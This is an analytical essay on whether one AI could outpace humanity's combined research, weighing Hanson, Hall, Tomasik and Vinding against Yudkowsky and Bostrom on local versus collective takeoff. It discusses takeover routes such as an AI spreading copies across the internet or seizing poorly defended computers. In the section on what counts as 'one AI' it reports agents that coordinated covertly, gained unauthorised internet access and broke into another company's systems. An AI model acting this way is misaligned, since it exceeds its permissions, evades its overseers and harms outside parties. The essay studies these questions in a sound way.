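# The innovation-race objection to fast AI takeoff: can one AI outpace all of humanity's research?

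## Intelligence explosions, takeoff, and what counts as one AI

Some forecasters expect a single artificial intelligence (AI) system, once it is about as good at research as a person, to improve itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Critics answer with the innovation-race objection, which is that such a system would have to outpace everyone else's combined research, and that this is unlikely because everyone else is also improving, trading and copying. The best known of these critics is the economist Robin Hanson, who argued the point at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008. Their blog posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and "foom" is still used as slang for a sudden jump in AI capability.

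People on both sides often conflate the question of whether AI will rise quickly with whether a single system or project will win.

### Good's argument

The idea behind the debate goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected people to build one very intelligent machine and machines of that kind to design all the later ones. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the core of the argument in the essay *Technological Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence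 far behind. In an earlier version, Good (1962) described the step more concretely, with people educating the machine, teaching it about its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. The failed prediction does little to weaken his argument, which is about what follows once such a machine exists.

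Good compares the machine with "any man", one person at a time. A machine could outperform every living researcher individually and still produce much less research than all of them together. Good also gives no timetable, and his reasoning applies equally to one machine or to a thousand machines with different owners. The innovation-race objection is directed at the step from "smarter than any person" to "ahead of everybody", which needs a further argument.

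Good's argument also depends on repetition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes one AI creating a second, which creates a third, with each better at AI research than the one before. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses the term very broadly. It covers everything from people doing almost all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. The term also covers loops that only speed progress up by some multiple, or that die out.

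In this sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. Ord's early examples are AI being used to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. The remaining dispute is over how strong this loop gets, and whether each turn brings enough improvement to make the next one quicker (which depends on growth equations covered later).

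An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster and faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a lab can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories. Their definition applies equally to a single machine or a whole industry.

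### Fast or slow, local or collective

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to define its start and end in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that gave the debate much of its vocabulary. In his account, takeoff begins when a machine matches the intelligence of a representative adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined.

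Writers define the speeds of takeoff differently. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives his three speeds: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A chapter later, Bostrom extends "fast" to weeks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, counts self-improvement over years or decades as "soft", so a three-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and soft on LessWrong. A fast takeoff usually means one that lasts days to months, but a given writer may have a different limit in mind.

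The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the machine's intelligence. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever reached. A "slow" takeoff can therefore still be disruptive and very fast by normal standards.

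These definitions leave open who takes off. In a local takeoff, a single system or project pulls far ahead of everyone else, while in a collective takeoff many AI systems, firms and countries advance together. Yudkowsky draws nearly the same distinction. *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists as an open question whether to expect a "local" explosion in one project or a "global" one across the whole economy. Either kind of takeoff can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

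| | Local: one project pulls far ahead | Collective: many advance together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (days to months) | One AI and a small team find a breakthrough and soon outperform the rest of the world | Many AIs trade and share insights at machine speed, and the AI economy as a whole takes off |
| **Slow** (years to decades) | One company or country builds on a modest lead year after year, and rivals never manage to copy it | Better AI spreads through the economy, growth speeds up, and nobody gets far ahead |

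The innovation-race objection is to the scenario in the top left cell. Hanson describes this scenario in *The Age of Em*, as quoted in Muehlhauser (2016). It starts with one AI system and a small supporting team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, which quickly leads to several related innovations. Before long, the AI is more effective than the rest of the world put together at key tasks of "theft or innovation".

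The cell to its right is often left out of the argument, though it has long had a defender. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, recounts that the engineer J. Storrs Hall doubted a lone AI would do best by working only on itself, but still thought a hard takeoff possible once enough AIs were networked together. AIs that think faster than people can also share insights with one another faster than with people, so the AI economy could grow very quickly with no single AI in charge of it. Hanson, the leading opponent of local takeoff, also expects what most people would call extremely fast change. He has argued that if AI alters growth as much as farming and industry did, the world economy might double every quarter, or even every week.

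A faster takeoff makes concentration in one project more likely. Bostrom reasons that if takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, while over decades several projects could be taking off at once. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

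However, both arguments work only if the rival stays behind. If the leader sells access to its best model, or if the key discovery leaks, the followers speed up too. A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely only if discoveries spread more slowly than the takeoff happens. Whether they do depends on firms, secrecy and markets, not just on how fast the machines are.

### Crossover and decisive strategic advantage

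Two more of Bostrom's terms mark stages on the way to a local takeoff. Crossover is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving an AI into three parts: the work of the system itself, the work of the project that runs it, and whatever useful work the rest of the world contributes. Crossover comes when the system's own part is larger than the other two together:

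$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

Here $O$ stands for "optimization power", Bostrom's term for design effort weighted by its quality. Past this point, the effort going into the next improvement grows in proportion to the system's capability, and the feedback becomes strong.

*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a useful product that is far from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. If Google's products organised nearly everything its employees did, a 10% improvement to all of those products might make the staff close to 10% more productive, and Google would be at crossover or near it.

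In Bostrom's sketch, a system passes crossover well before it matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. It can be the main source of its own improvement while the rest of the world still does far more research in total, most of it on other things. KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that before crossover, most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

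A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Advantages of every kind count towards it, technological or not. It requires much more than being first, richest or even several years ahead. It also concerns power, while the other terms concern research. A project could pass crossover and never come near domination, for instance because governments step in.

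The discussion under *Superintelligence 7* shows how much depends on who holds the advantage. One commenter gave the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the standard example, arguing that the United States could have dominated the world by using its few early bombs on Soviet cities. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace replied more narrowly that the United States may have been able to dominate the world this way, but it was already a large fraction of the world, and the small group who built the bomb would have found it hard to do the same.

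### Four meanings of "one AI"

That reply raises a problem for the whole debate, because we can't say whether one AI could outpace everyone else without first defining "one AI". The systems that could count as one AI differ enormously in size.

The smallest thing that could count as one AI is a single program running on some set of computers, with its own memory and task. The next largest is a model together with all its copies. A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available computers allow. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a shared goal a "copy clan". One advantage of such a group is that it could avoid the quarrels and divided loyalties of a human organisation. It is an open question whether copies of today's models would behave as one agent, but separate runs can act together. Chan and colleagues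 describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A company is a larger unit still, made up of all its models, computers and human staff. The largest unit is a country, which includes every AI company on its territory and a government that could merge them or take them over.

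Writers in the 2000s mostly had the first of these in mind, or something close to it. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and such an AI was usually imagined in a laboratory with a few programmers. Even in 2014 Bostrom took seriously the possibility of "nine hackers in a basement", and noted that a system able to run on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. In these scenarios the four meanings hardly need separating, because the program, its copies and the project are all tiny compared with the world, and if the program takes off, it does so more or less alone.

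In late 2026, a few companies build the most capable AI models, at a cost no basement project could afford, and each model runs in many copies. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so a better measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

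These figures describe recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense. Whether they put anyone near crossover depends on what counts as "one AI". If it is a single running program, no AI is close, because each copy does only a tiny share of the work on its successor. If it is all the copies of a model together, their contribution is already large and has been growing month by month. If it is the company, its engineers are part of the system, and the outside inputs are mainly chips, data, money and other people's published research.

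What counts as one AI also determines who its rivals are. If it is a single program, its rivals include its own makers and thousands of identical copies, and it is hard to believe that it could out-research all of them. At the other extreme, if the United States counts as one AI, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are on the same side, and the race is between countries, one of which starts with a large share of the world's AI research. The objection matters most when the AI is a company. It would be astonishing for something as small as a company to outpace everyone else, but its computers might soon support a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers, which no laboratory in the seed-AI stories had.

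## The objection, premise by premise

The innovation-race objection began in November 2008, when Hanson asked his blog readers to think like venture capitalists and judge a business plan from an imaginary company called UberTool. That post is now the first chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### UberTool and Engelbart

The plan relies on people using tools to make other tools. Sometimes tools improve each other in a loop, where one helps improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and by his count at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

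UberTool claims to have found the next one. It plans to spend millions pushing its tools through the circle, selling a few minor patents but keeping the important improvements for its own toolmakers. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

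The next day Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a real case. Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to use computers for "augmenting human intellect". In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, he explains that he means a whole way of working and not "isolated clever tricks". In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson acknowledges that Engelbart never suggested his group might take over the world. But Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and his skilled team was using the tools it built to build better ones, as UberTool would need to do.

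Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. In *Friendly Teams*, the third post, Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asks why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to expect the same feat from a small team of AI minds, or from a single one.

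### The economic version

J. Storrs Hall came to a similar view through an argument about investment. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that after half a century of failed attempts to build an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely, the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". In a 2008 conference paper, which he retold the next year in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, he considers how an AI about as capable as one person should invest its resources to get the best return. Hall thinks it should almost never work on itself, because it will do better by selling whatever it is best at and buying its improvements from specialists. For example, an AI that tries to make its own chips may well get better at it, but Intel will also be improving.

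Brian Tomasik gave the argument its most compact form in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). Crediting Hall, he says that an AI improving itself into a world superpower would need to outpace the entire world economy, meaning 7 billion people plus their natural resources and physical capital. He observes that many people want power, and that they usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley instead of plotting in a basement.

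Tomasik allows two reasons why an AI might be different. It might think of a strategy for domination that no human has thought of, or it might spread copies of itself across the internet. He is sceptical about the strategy but takes the copying more seriously, and he thinks even a human-level AI might seize control of infrastructure this way. I think this is a real danger, but it doesn't refute the objection, because an AI could win by breaking into other people's computers without out-researching anyone.

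### Five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The rest of the world keeps improving, so the AI has to catch a moving target.
2. One AI starts with a tiny share of the world's research effort.
3. It gains more from trade than from working alone.
4. Its discoveries diffuse to everyone else.
5. Progress needs many separate innovations, so no single insight puts one project far ahead.

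Therefore, no single AI outpaces the rest of the world.

All three authors rely on the AI's small size at the start. In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson guessed that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to dominant. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that this would all happen in a week. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and further gains afterward.

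The moving-target premise comes mainly from Hall, though Hanson also used it when he debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011. Hanson pointed out that everybody else has computers in their basements, so the winning machine has to beat all of those as well.

Trade is central to Hall's and Tomasik's arguments. Hanson had made a related point in a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, where he argued that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. He also argued that a local takeoff requires a very unusual technology. Progress in it must depend only on advances within the same field, a small group must be able to produce those advances at will, and those advances alone must be enough to take over the world.

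Hanson's fullest statement on diffusion lists factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap is smaller when information leaks or competitors need inputs from their rivals. It grows when early wins make later wins easier, or when a design depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Hall makes the narrower point that advances in software quickly end up in tools any programmer can use.

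Hanson argues that Engelbart failed because success required many innovations, and he makes the same case about machines in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor can have thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. Tomasik adds a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, so a project needs experts in many areas and cannot be smaller than a certain size. It can hire those experts, but then it is no longer a small group. Hall hardly uses this premise, mentioning only that bottlenecks slow down any complex system.

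The conclusion does not need all five premises, and the one about trade is the easiest to drop. Hall's argument shows at most that an AI that cuts itself off does worse than one that trades. Even UberTool traded a little, by selling a few patents. A company can sell its services, buy its chips from the best supplier, keep its best methods secret and still pull ahead of everyone.

The moving-target premise, that the rest of the world keeps improving, is necessary but too weak on its own. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the world's research effort and doubles its own every month, while everyone else's doubles every year. The AI overtakes them in about 22 months. The objection needs the rest of the world to improve about as fast as the AI does, and the other premises have to explain why it would.

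The objection depends on two premises together: innovations spread to rivals, and progress requires many separate innovations. Diffusion limits an AI's lead because whatever speeds up the AI soon speeds up its rivals. But diffusion takes time, so if a single discovery could multiply one system's ability overnight, a leak three months later would be too late. Needing many innovations isn't enough by itself either, because a project that kept thousands of small improvements secret, and used each to find the next, could build up an enormous lead over several years.

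The premise about many innovations also has a gap, because thousands of small insights do not have to come from thousands of separate organisations. In Engelbart's day they more or less did, because a small team had few people to try things out. Sandberg's minimum size likewise assumes that a project grows by hiring. An AI project can also grow by running more copies, and if those copies are good researchers in many fields, it can produce much of the variety of insights itself. It would still lack the experience of outside users, which Hanson counted as a source of insight alongside the builders.

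### Losing at the start, or never catching up

The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that a lone AI loses the innovation race at the start. An AI about as good as one human researcher adds about as much as one more researcher would, and it falls behind if it tries to do everything itself. This follows almost directly from its small size. Yudkowsky agrees, describing a new AI as a baby that would "almost immediately flatline" if it had to improve itself, so its programmers have to push it along.

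Hall defends the strong reading, on which the AI never catches up. He writes that an AI attempting solitary self-improvement will "steadily fall farther and farther behind" the general marketplace. He concedes that if the market's rate of progress stayed fixed, an AI that grew rich through trade would eventually be large enough to match it, and could then sensibly work alone. But once human-level AI is cheap, everyone can employ it. More minds then work on better chips and software everywhere, so as the AI grows, the size it must reach before working alone makes sense grows too.

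The step from the weak reading to the strong one works only if the AI and the market are on the same growth curve. Hall's calculation assumes they are, because in it the AI is one human-equivalent worker and everyone else can buy the same kind of worker at the same falling price. If one AI found a better way of thinking that others took years to copy, Hall's reasoning would no longer apply, so the fact that an AI starts behind is poor evidence that it will stay behind.

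### Is the overnight takeoff circular?

Hall also disputes an assumption often made by people who expect an overnight takeoff, that an AI would be exceptionally good at improving software because it is software itself. First, he argues that if this were easy for machines, fairly narrow programs could already do it, and human programmers would have assistants that drastically improved their performance. In 2009 he saw steady progress and "no huge explosion". Second, he argues that the hard part of programming is high-level design, which draws on every kind of thinking. An AI's skill at improving itself should therefore roughly match its general ability, and a human-level AI would improve itself about as fast as one person could, which is hardly at all.

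Hall concludes that many of these stories are circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point", when the takeoff is meant to explain those capabilities.

Some takeoff stories deserve the charge of circularity, but an assumption is circular only if nothing else supports it, and Yudkowsky offers other support. In one of his main scenarios, the AI begins "dumber than the researchers" and makes up for it by working much faster. In the 2011 debate, he said that a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. If a program let a chip do the brain's kind of work a million times faster, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. In another scenario, a slowly improving AI suddenly acquires far more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly defended machines. In both scenarios, the early advantage comes from hardware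 that already exists, not from the takeoff.

Hall is still partly right. In each of these scenarios, the AI has speed or computing power far beyond human ability before self-improvement has done much, so it's fair to ask where that advantage comes from and why rivals don't have it too. Fast chips explain the advantage but not why rivals lack it, since they can buy the same chips. Yudkowsky's argument also requires one project to learn how to use the chips effectively before the others do.

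Hall doubted rapid self-improvement partly because he saw no AI programming assistants in 2009. That reason no longer holds, because such assistants now exist and AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. However, these companies sell the assistants to programmers all over the world, much as Hall expected, so his reason for thinking the gains would spread has held up fairly well.

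### Yudkowsky's reply on redesigning the mind

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that UberTool would fail. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, he explains why with invented numbers. Suppose Engelbart expects cutting and pasting text to make people 20% better at intellectual work, but overestimates tenfold how much of that work consists of struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%. A mouse doesn't help with the hard part of writing, which happens in the brain, so people become only slightly better at building the next round of tools.

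A project's reliance on outside progress makes this worse. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, improving its own work by 50% speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. A project whose 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then a further 1% will not outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains. This is the innovation-race objection, and its leading opponent has stated it about as well as its supporters have.

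Yudkowsky denies that the Engelbart example carries over to AI, because Engelbart's tools never redesigned the minds that used them. People invented writing, science and computers with brains that evolution built and that they cannot rewrite. In his words, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Suppose someone gives an AI the programming problem of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind.

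Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses a thought experiment to distinguish strong feedback loops from weak ones. If Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, Yudkowsky guessed, chips would double in power every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. With sealed machines from ten years in the future, they would double every seventeen. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, however, chips six doublings better would make them think 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by about the same factor. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. The loop with human engineers may therefore be stronger than Yudkowsky guessed, but it would have to be very much stronger to match the loop in which the engineers are software.

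Hanson was not persuaded that redesigning a mind is special. He replied that many important innovations have opened up new things for people to change deliberately, and the growth rate has very rarely jumped as a result. He also distrusted concepts invented to describe the far future, and wanted them to prove useful on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it well. This concession shows that familiar patterns can fail without warning, but not that they are likely to fail in this case.

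Yudkowsky's reply seems right to me about why Engelbart failed, and it removes most of the case's value as a precedent. The team's progress depended on human thinking, which its tools did not automate. Hanson's explanation, that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, also fits the facts. One failed project can't settle which explanation matters more, especially since this one also ran out of money.

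The reply does not show that an AI would succeed where Engelbart failed. Yudkowsky himself discusses Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko could modify its own rules, including the rules it used to find new rules, but its progress still stalled. A system that can redesign itself also needs each improvement to make the next one easier to find.

Redesigning a mind does not by itself keep the benefits in one place, so Yudkowsky argues for that separately. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that they could hardly exchange what their systems had learned, so he expected an AI's improvements to stay with that AI. This was a reasonable description of the field at the time. The argument is less convincing now because most leading language models share the same broad design, which makes an improvement to one much more likely to work in another.

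Yudkowsky's own arithmetic suggests that the share of its progress a project produces for itself matters most, not whether it edits its own mind. An AI that rewrites its code every night is still partly in Engelbart's position if it waits years for other people's factories, while one that does most of the research on its successor has largely escaped that position, even if it never touches its own code. By that measure, the AI that now does a growing share of Anthropic's research and development is already very different from Engelbart's mouse and text editor.

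The Intel test would show how different AI development is from Engelbart's case. It would give an AI company next year's model today and measure how much sooner the model after that arrived. Engelbart would still be a fair comparison if it arrived a few weeks sooner, but not if development time halved, and halved again with the next model.

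## Would an AI gain more by trading than by improving itself alone?

Hall's case for trade rests on a calculation that compares what a new AI would gain by working on its own design with what it could buy with its earnings. The calculation appears in his 2008 workshop paper, *Engineering Utopia*, and in his Foresight Institute essay.

### The AI as accountant

Hall starts by estimating how many people work on improving AI. Scientists and engineers make up about 1% of the US population, and he guesses that 1% of those work in fields related to cognitive science, which gives 30,000 people. He then supposes that they improve AI at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to double in power roughly every eighteen months. That is growth of about 59% a year, so each researcher contributes

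$$\frac{0.59}{30{,}000} \approx 0.00002$$

A human-level AI that spent a whole year working on itself would therefore end the year about 0.002% better.

Hall doesn't expect the AI to be able to spend the whole year improving itself. It has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business, so it can reinvest at most its profit margin, which he puts at 10%. That is a thousand times the share of effort that society puts into improving AI, but the 10% limit cuts the AI's gain to 0.0002% a year. The machines on sale, by contrast, get 59% better each year. Hall concludes that the AI should take an ordinary job, such as accountancy, and use its pay to upgrade its hardware each year.

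Hall says the result holds even if the AI reinvests everything and the field needs only 1% as many researchers to keep up its pace. If the field needed 300 researchers instead of 30,000, the AI working alone would improve by about 0.2% a year, still about 300 times slower than the market.

The break-even point for working alone rises as the rest of the field grows. With the same numbers, an accountant AI that doubles in size every eighteen months would match 30,000 researchers in about 22 years, which would be enough if the market's pace had stayed fixed. But if cheap AI workers make the field double every eighteen months too, the field would by then have the equivalent of 900 million researchers, and the AI would still be one thirty-thousandth of its size.

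In his robustness check, Hall varies how much one mind can achieve, but he still assumes that the AI is one mind. A project that could run 30,000 copies from the first day would start at the original break-even point. Hall knew this, and his forecast for a community of such AIs is far more dramatic.

Research is also worth more to whoever can apply it on a larger scale. Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that spending $1 million to improve all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company, but a great one for a $1 billion company. The first gets back about $100,000 and the second about $10 million. Hall's accountant is like the small company because it can use a discovery on only one machine's worth of work, while an AI company can use the same discovery on every chip it runs.

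Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Hall's essay by linking to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which opens with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and plans to spend the $500 it pays him each year, so his money never compounds. Hall's accountant does reinvest, so it gets a feedback loop from trade as well as from self-improvement, but the two loops run at different speeds. Yudkowsky notes that an investment returning a hundredfold in a year is much worse than one returning 0.1% in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting the gains. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. He therefore expects an AI to start with quick changes to its own code, then rent existing computers, and wait for new chips only as a last resort.

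Hall could accept all of this arithmetic, because he estimates that an AI working alone would gain less than 0.1% a year. The disagreement is about how much a mind can improve itself, and Hall's figure is an average over human researchers in 2008.

### Why even a better AI would trade

Hall's accountant is no better than a person at anything. It might seem that an AI better than everyone else at every job would have no use for trade, but the economic principle of comparative advantage says otherwise. What matters is what each side gives up to make a thing. Suppose that in one month an AI or a chip firm could make either of these:

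| | Software upgrades | Chip upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 5 |
| Chip firm | 2 | 4 |

The AI is better than the firm at making both software and chip upgrades. But for each chip upgrade, the AI gives up two software upgrades, while the firm gives up only half a software upgrade. Working alone, the AI might spend 60% of the month on software and the rest on chips, and finish with six software upgrades and two chip upgrades. If it makes only software and trades three upgrades for three of the firm's chip upgrades, it finishes with seven and three. The firm also gains, finishing with three software upgrades and one chip upgrade. Alone, it could have made only one and a half software upgrades along with that chip upgrade.

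This is a strong argument against doing everything alone, even for a powerful AI. It is less relevant to who wins, because both sides gain from a trade but not necessarily equally, and a leader can keep pulling ahead while it trades with everyone. The example also assumes that both kinds of upgrade are for sale.

Having to wait for people also makes trading with them less useful to a fast AI. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. A job that might seem to take an hour if it hired another digital mind would seem to take a month and a half if it hired a human. Such an AI would soon stop hiring people for purely mental work. It would still buy manufactured goods from them, because thinking faster doesn't make a factory run faster.

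### A model of the choice

The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, turned the choice between trade and self-improvement into a small mathematical model. An AI's intelligence $I$ depends on its software $S$, which it has to design itself, and its hardware $H$, which it has to buy. It puts a share $a$ of its effort into software and uses the rest to earn money for hardware:

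$$\frac{dS}{dt} = b\,a\,I, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = c\,(1-a)\,I$$

Here $b$ is how much software a unit of effort produces, and $c$ is how much hardware the same effort can earn. Intelligence rises with $S^{\alpha}H^{\beta}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much software and hardware matter. The share that makes intelligence grow fastest is

$$a = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on its own design and half earning money. If software matters three times as much, it should spend three quarters on its own design.

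The price of hardware is missing from the answer, which is surprising. The AI does best when a little more effort adds the same growth whichever way it goes, and that happens when $S/H = \alpha b/\beta c$. To stay at that ratio, it has to add software and hardware in the same proportion, so

$$\frac{b\,a}{c\,(1-a)} = \frac{\alpha b}{\beta c}$$

Both $b$ and $c$ cancel. If the price of hardware halves, the AI buys twice as much with the same share of its effort. Hoffman gets the same share when wages rise steadily or hardware keeps getting cheaper, but the result is only approximate in those cases because his derivation treats the price as constant over each short step.

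It also depends on how he combines the two inputs, using a standard form economists call Cobb-Douglas. Cheaper hardware would free up effort for research if software and hardware were harder to substitute for each other, and would draw effort away from research if they were easier to substitute.

Outside investment lets the AI spend more of its effort on improving itself. Investors can pay for hardware but, in this model, not for better algorithms, so the AI can spend less time earning money and more time on its own design. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, it should stop earning and work only on its design once investors supply as much hardware as it could have bought by working full time. It still depends on trade, since others make the hardware.

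Hoffman's AI does much more of its own research than Hall's, mainly because Hall assumes that good software is for sale. An AI that can buy improvements from a field of 30,000 people has little reason to work alone and make one thirty-thousandth as much progress. But it can't buy the best algorithms if they are secret. Hoffman likewise argues that if projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is worthwhile, and a single winner is unlikely. If projects keep their algorithms private and put most of their effort into improving them, the situation starts to look like recursive self-improvement.

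In Hoffman's model, the AI spends most of its effort on self-improvement when software matters more than hardware or when someone else pays for the hardware, provided the best algorithms aren't for sale. It never spends all of its effort that way while it has to pay for its own hardware. The model includes no rivals doing their own research, so it shows the best way for a project to grow, but not whether the project would overtake anyone.

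### Humans and chimpanzees

Hall's argument concerns prices. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding agrees with Hanson that even rapid AI growth would probably be spread over many systems, but his reasons are more fundamental and concern the nature of intelligence. In *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Sotala summarises, Vinding takes intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals, and argues that this ability consists largely of tools. Some are in the brain and body, but others are machines, languages, institutions and trading networks, and no one person could make a laptop, or even a pencil, without them.

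Vinding argues that a human in isolation is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee, in response to the common claim that a superintelligent AI would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. He says that a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans went to the moon because millions of them could build up knowledge through language and work together. On this view, an AI as clever as one person would still need the abilities of a whole society, and the easiest way to get them is to cooperate with the society that already has them.

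In a related essay, *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding adds that an AI can't repeat the step from chimpanzees to humans, because we already have symbolic language and science, and chimpanzees have neither. An AI could improve our existing theories in physics or biology, perhaps by a lot.

Vinding makes a similar argument about machines. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many engines and generators already run at 15 to 40% of the highest efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Even a million times as many software designers would soon run short of hardware and energy. The argument seems right about engines but weaker about AI research, where much of the progress comes from better algorithms running on the same machines.

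Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from chimpanzees, arguing that no number of them can do the intellectual work of one human. He considers adding more minds the least effective way to increase thinking power, making minds bigger or faster more effective, and designing them better the most effective. He suspects that having ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would bring no gain. If he's right, Hall's method of counting human equivalents leaves out the most important variable.

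Yudkowsky knows that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is messy, because humans are also more numerous and much better at communicating. He sets out an argument like Vinding's, that most of the human advantage came from a one-time gain in sharing knowledge, and gives two main replies. First, chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual ability matters too. Second, humans may have only just crossed the communication threshold, whereas AIs could copy their best researcher thousands of times and transfer whole skills between the copies. He concedes that the first small step in sharing knowledge might have been worth more than all the later ones, but asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech.

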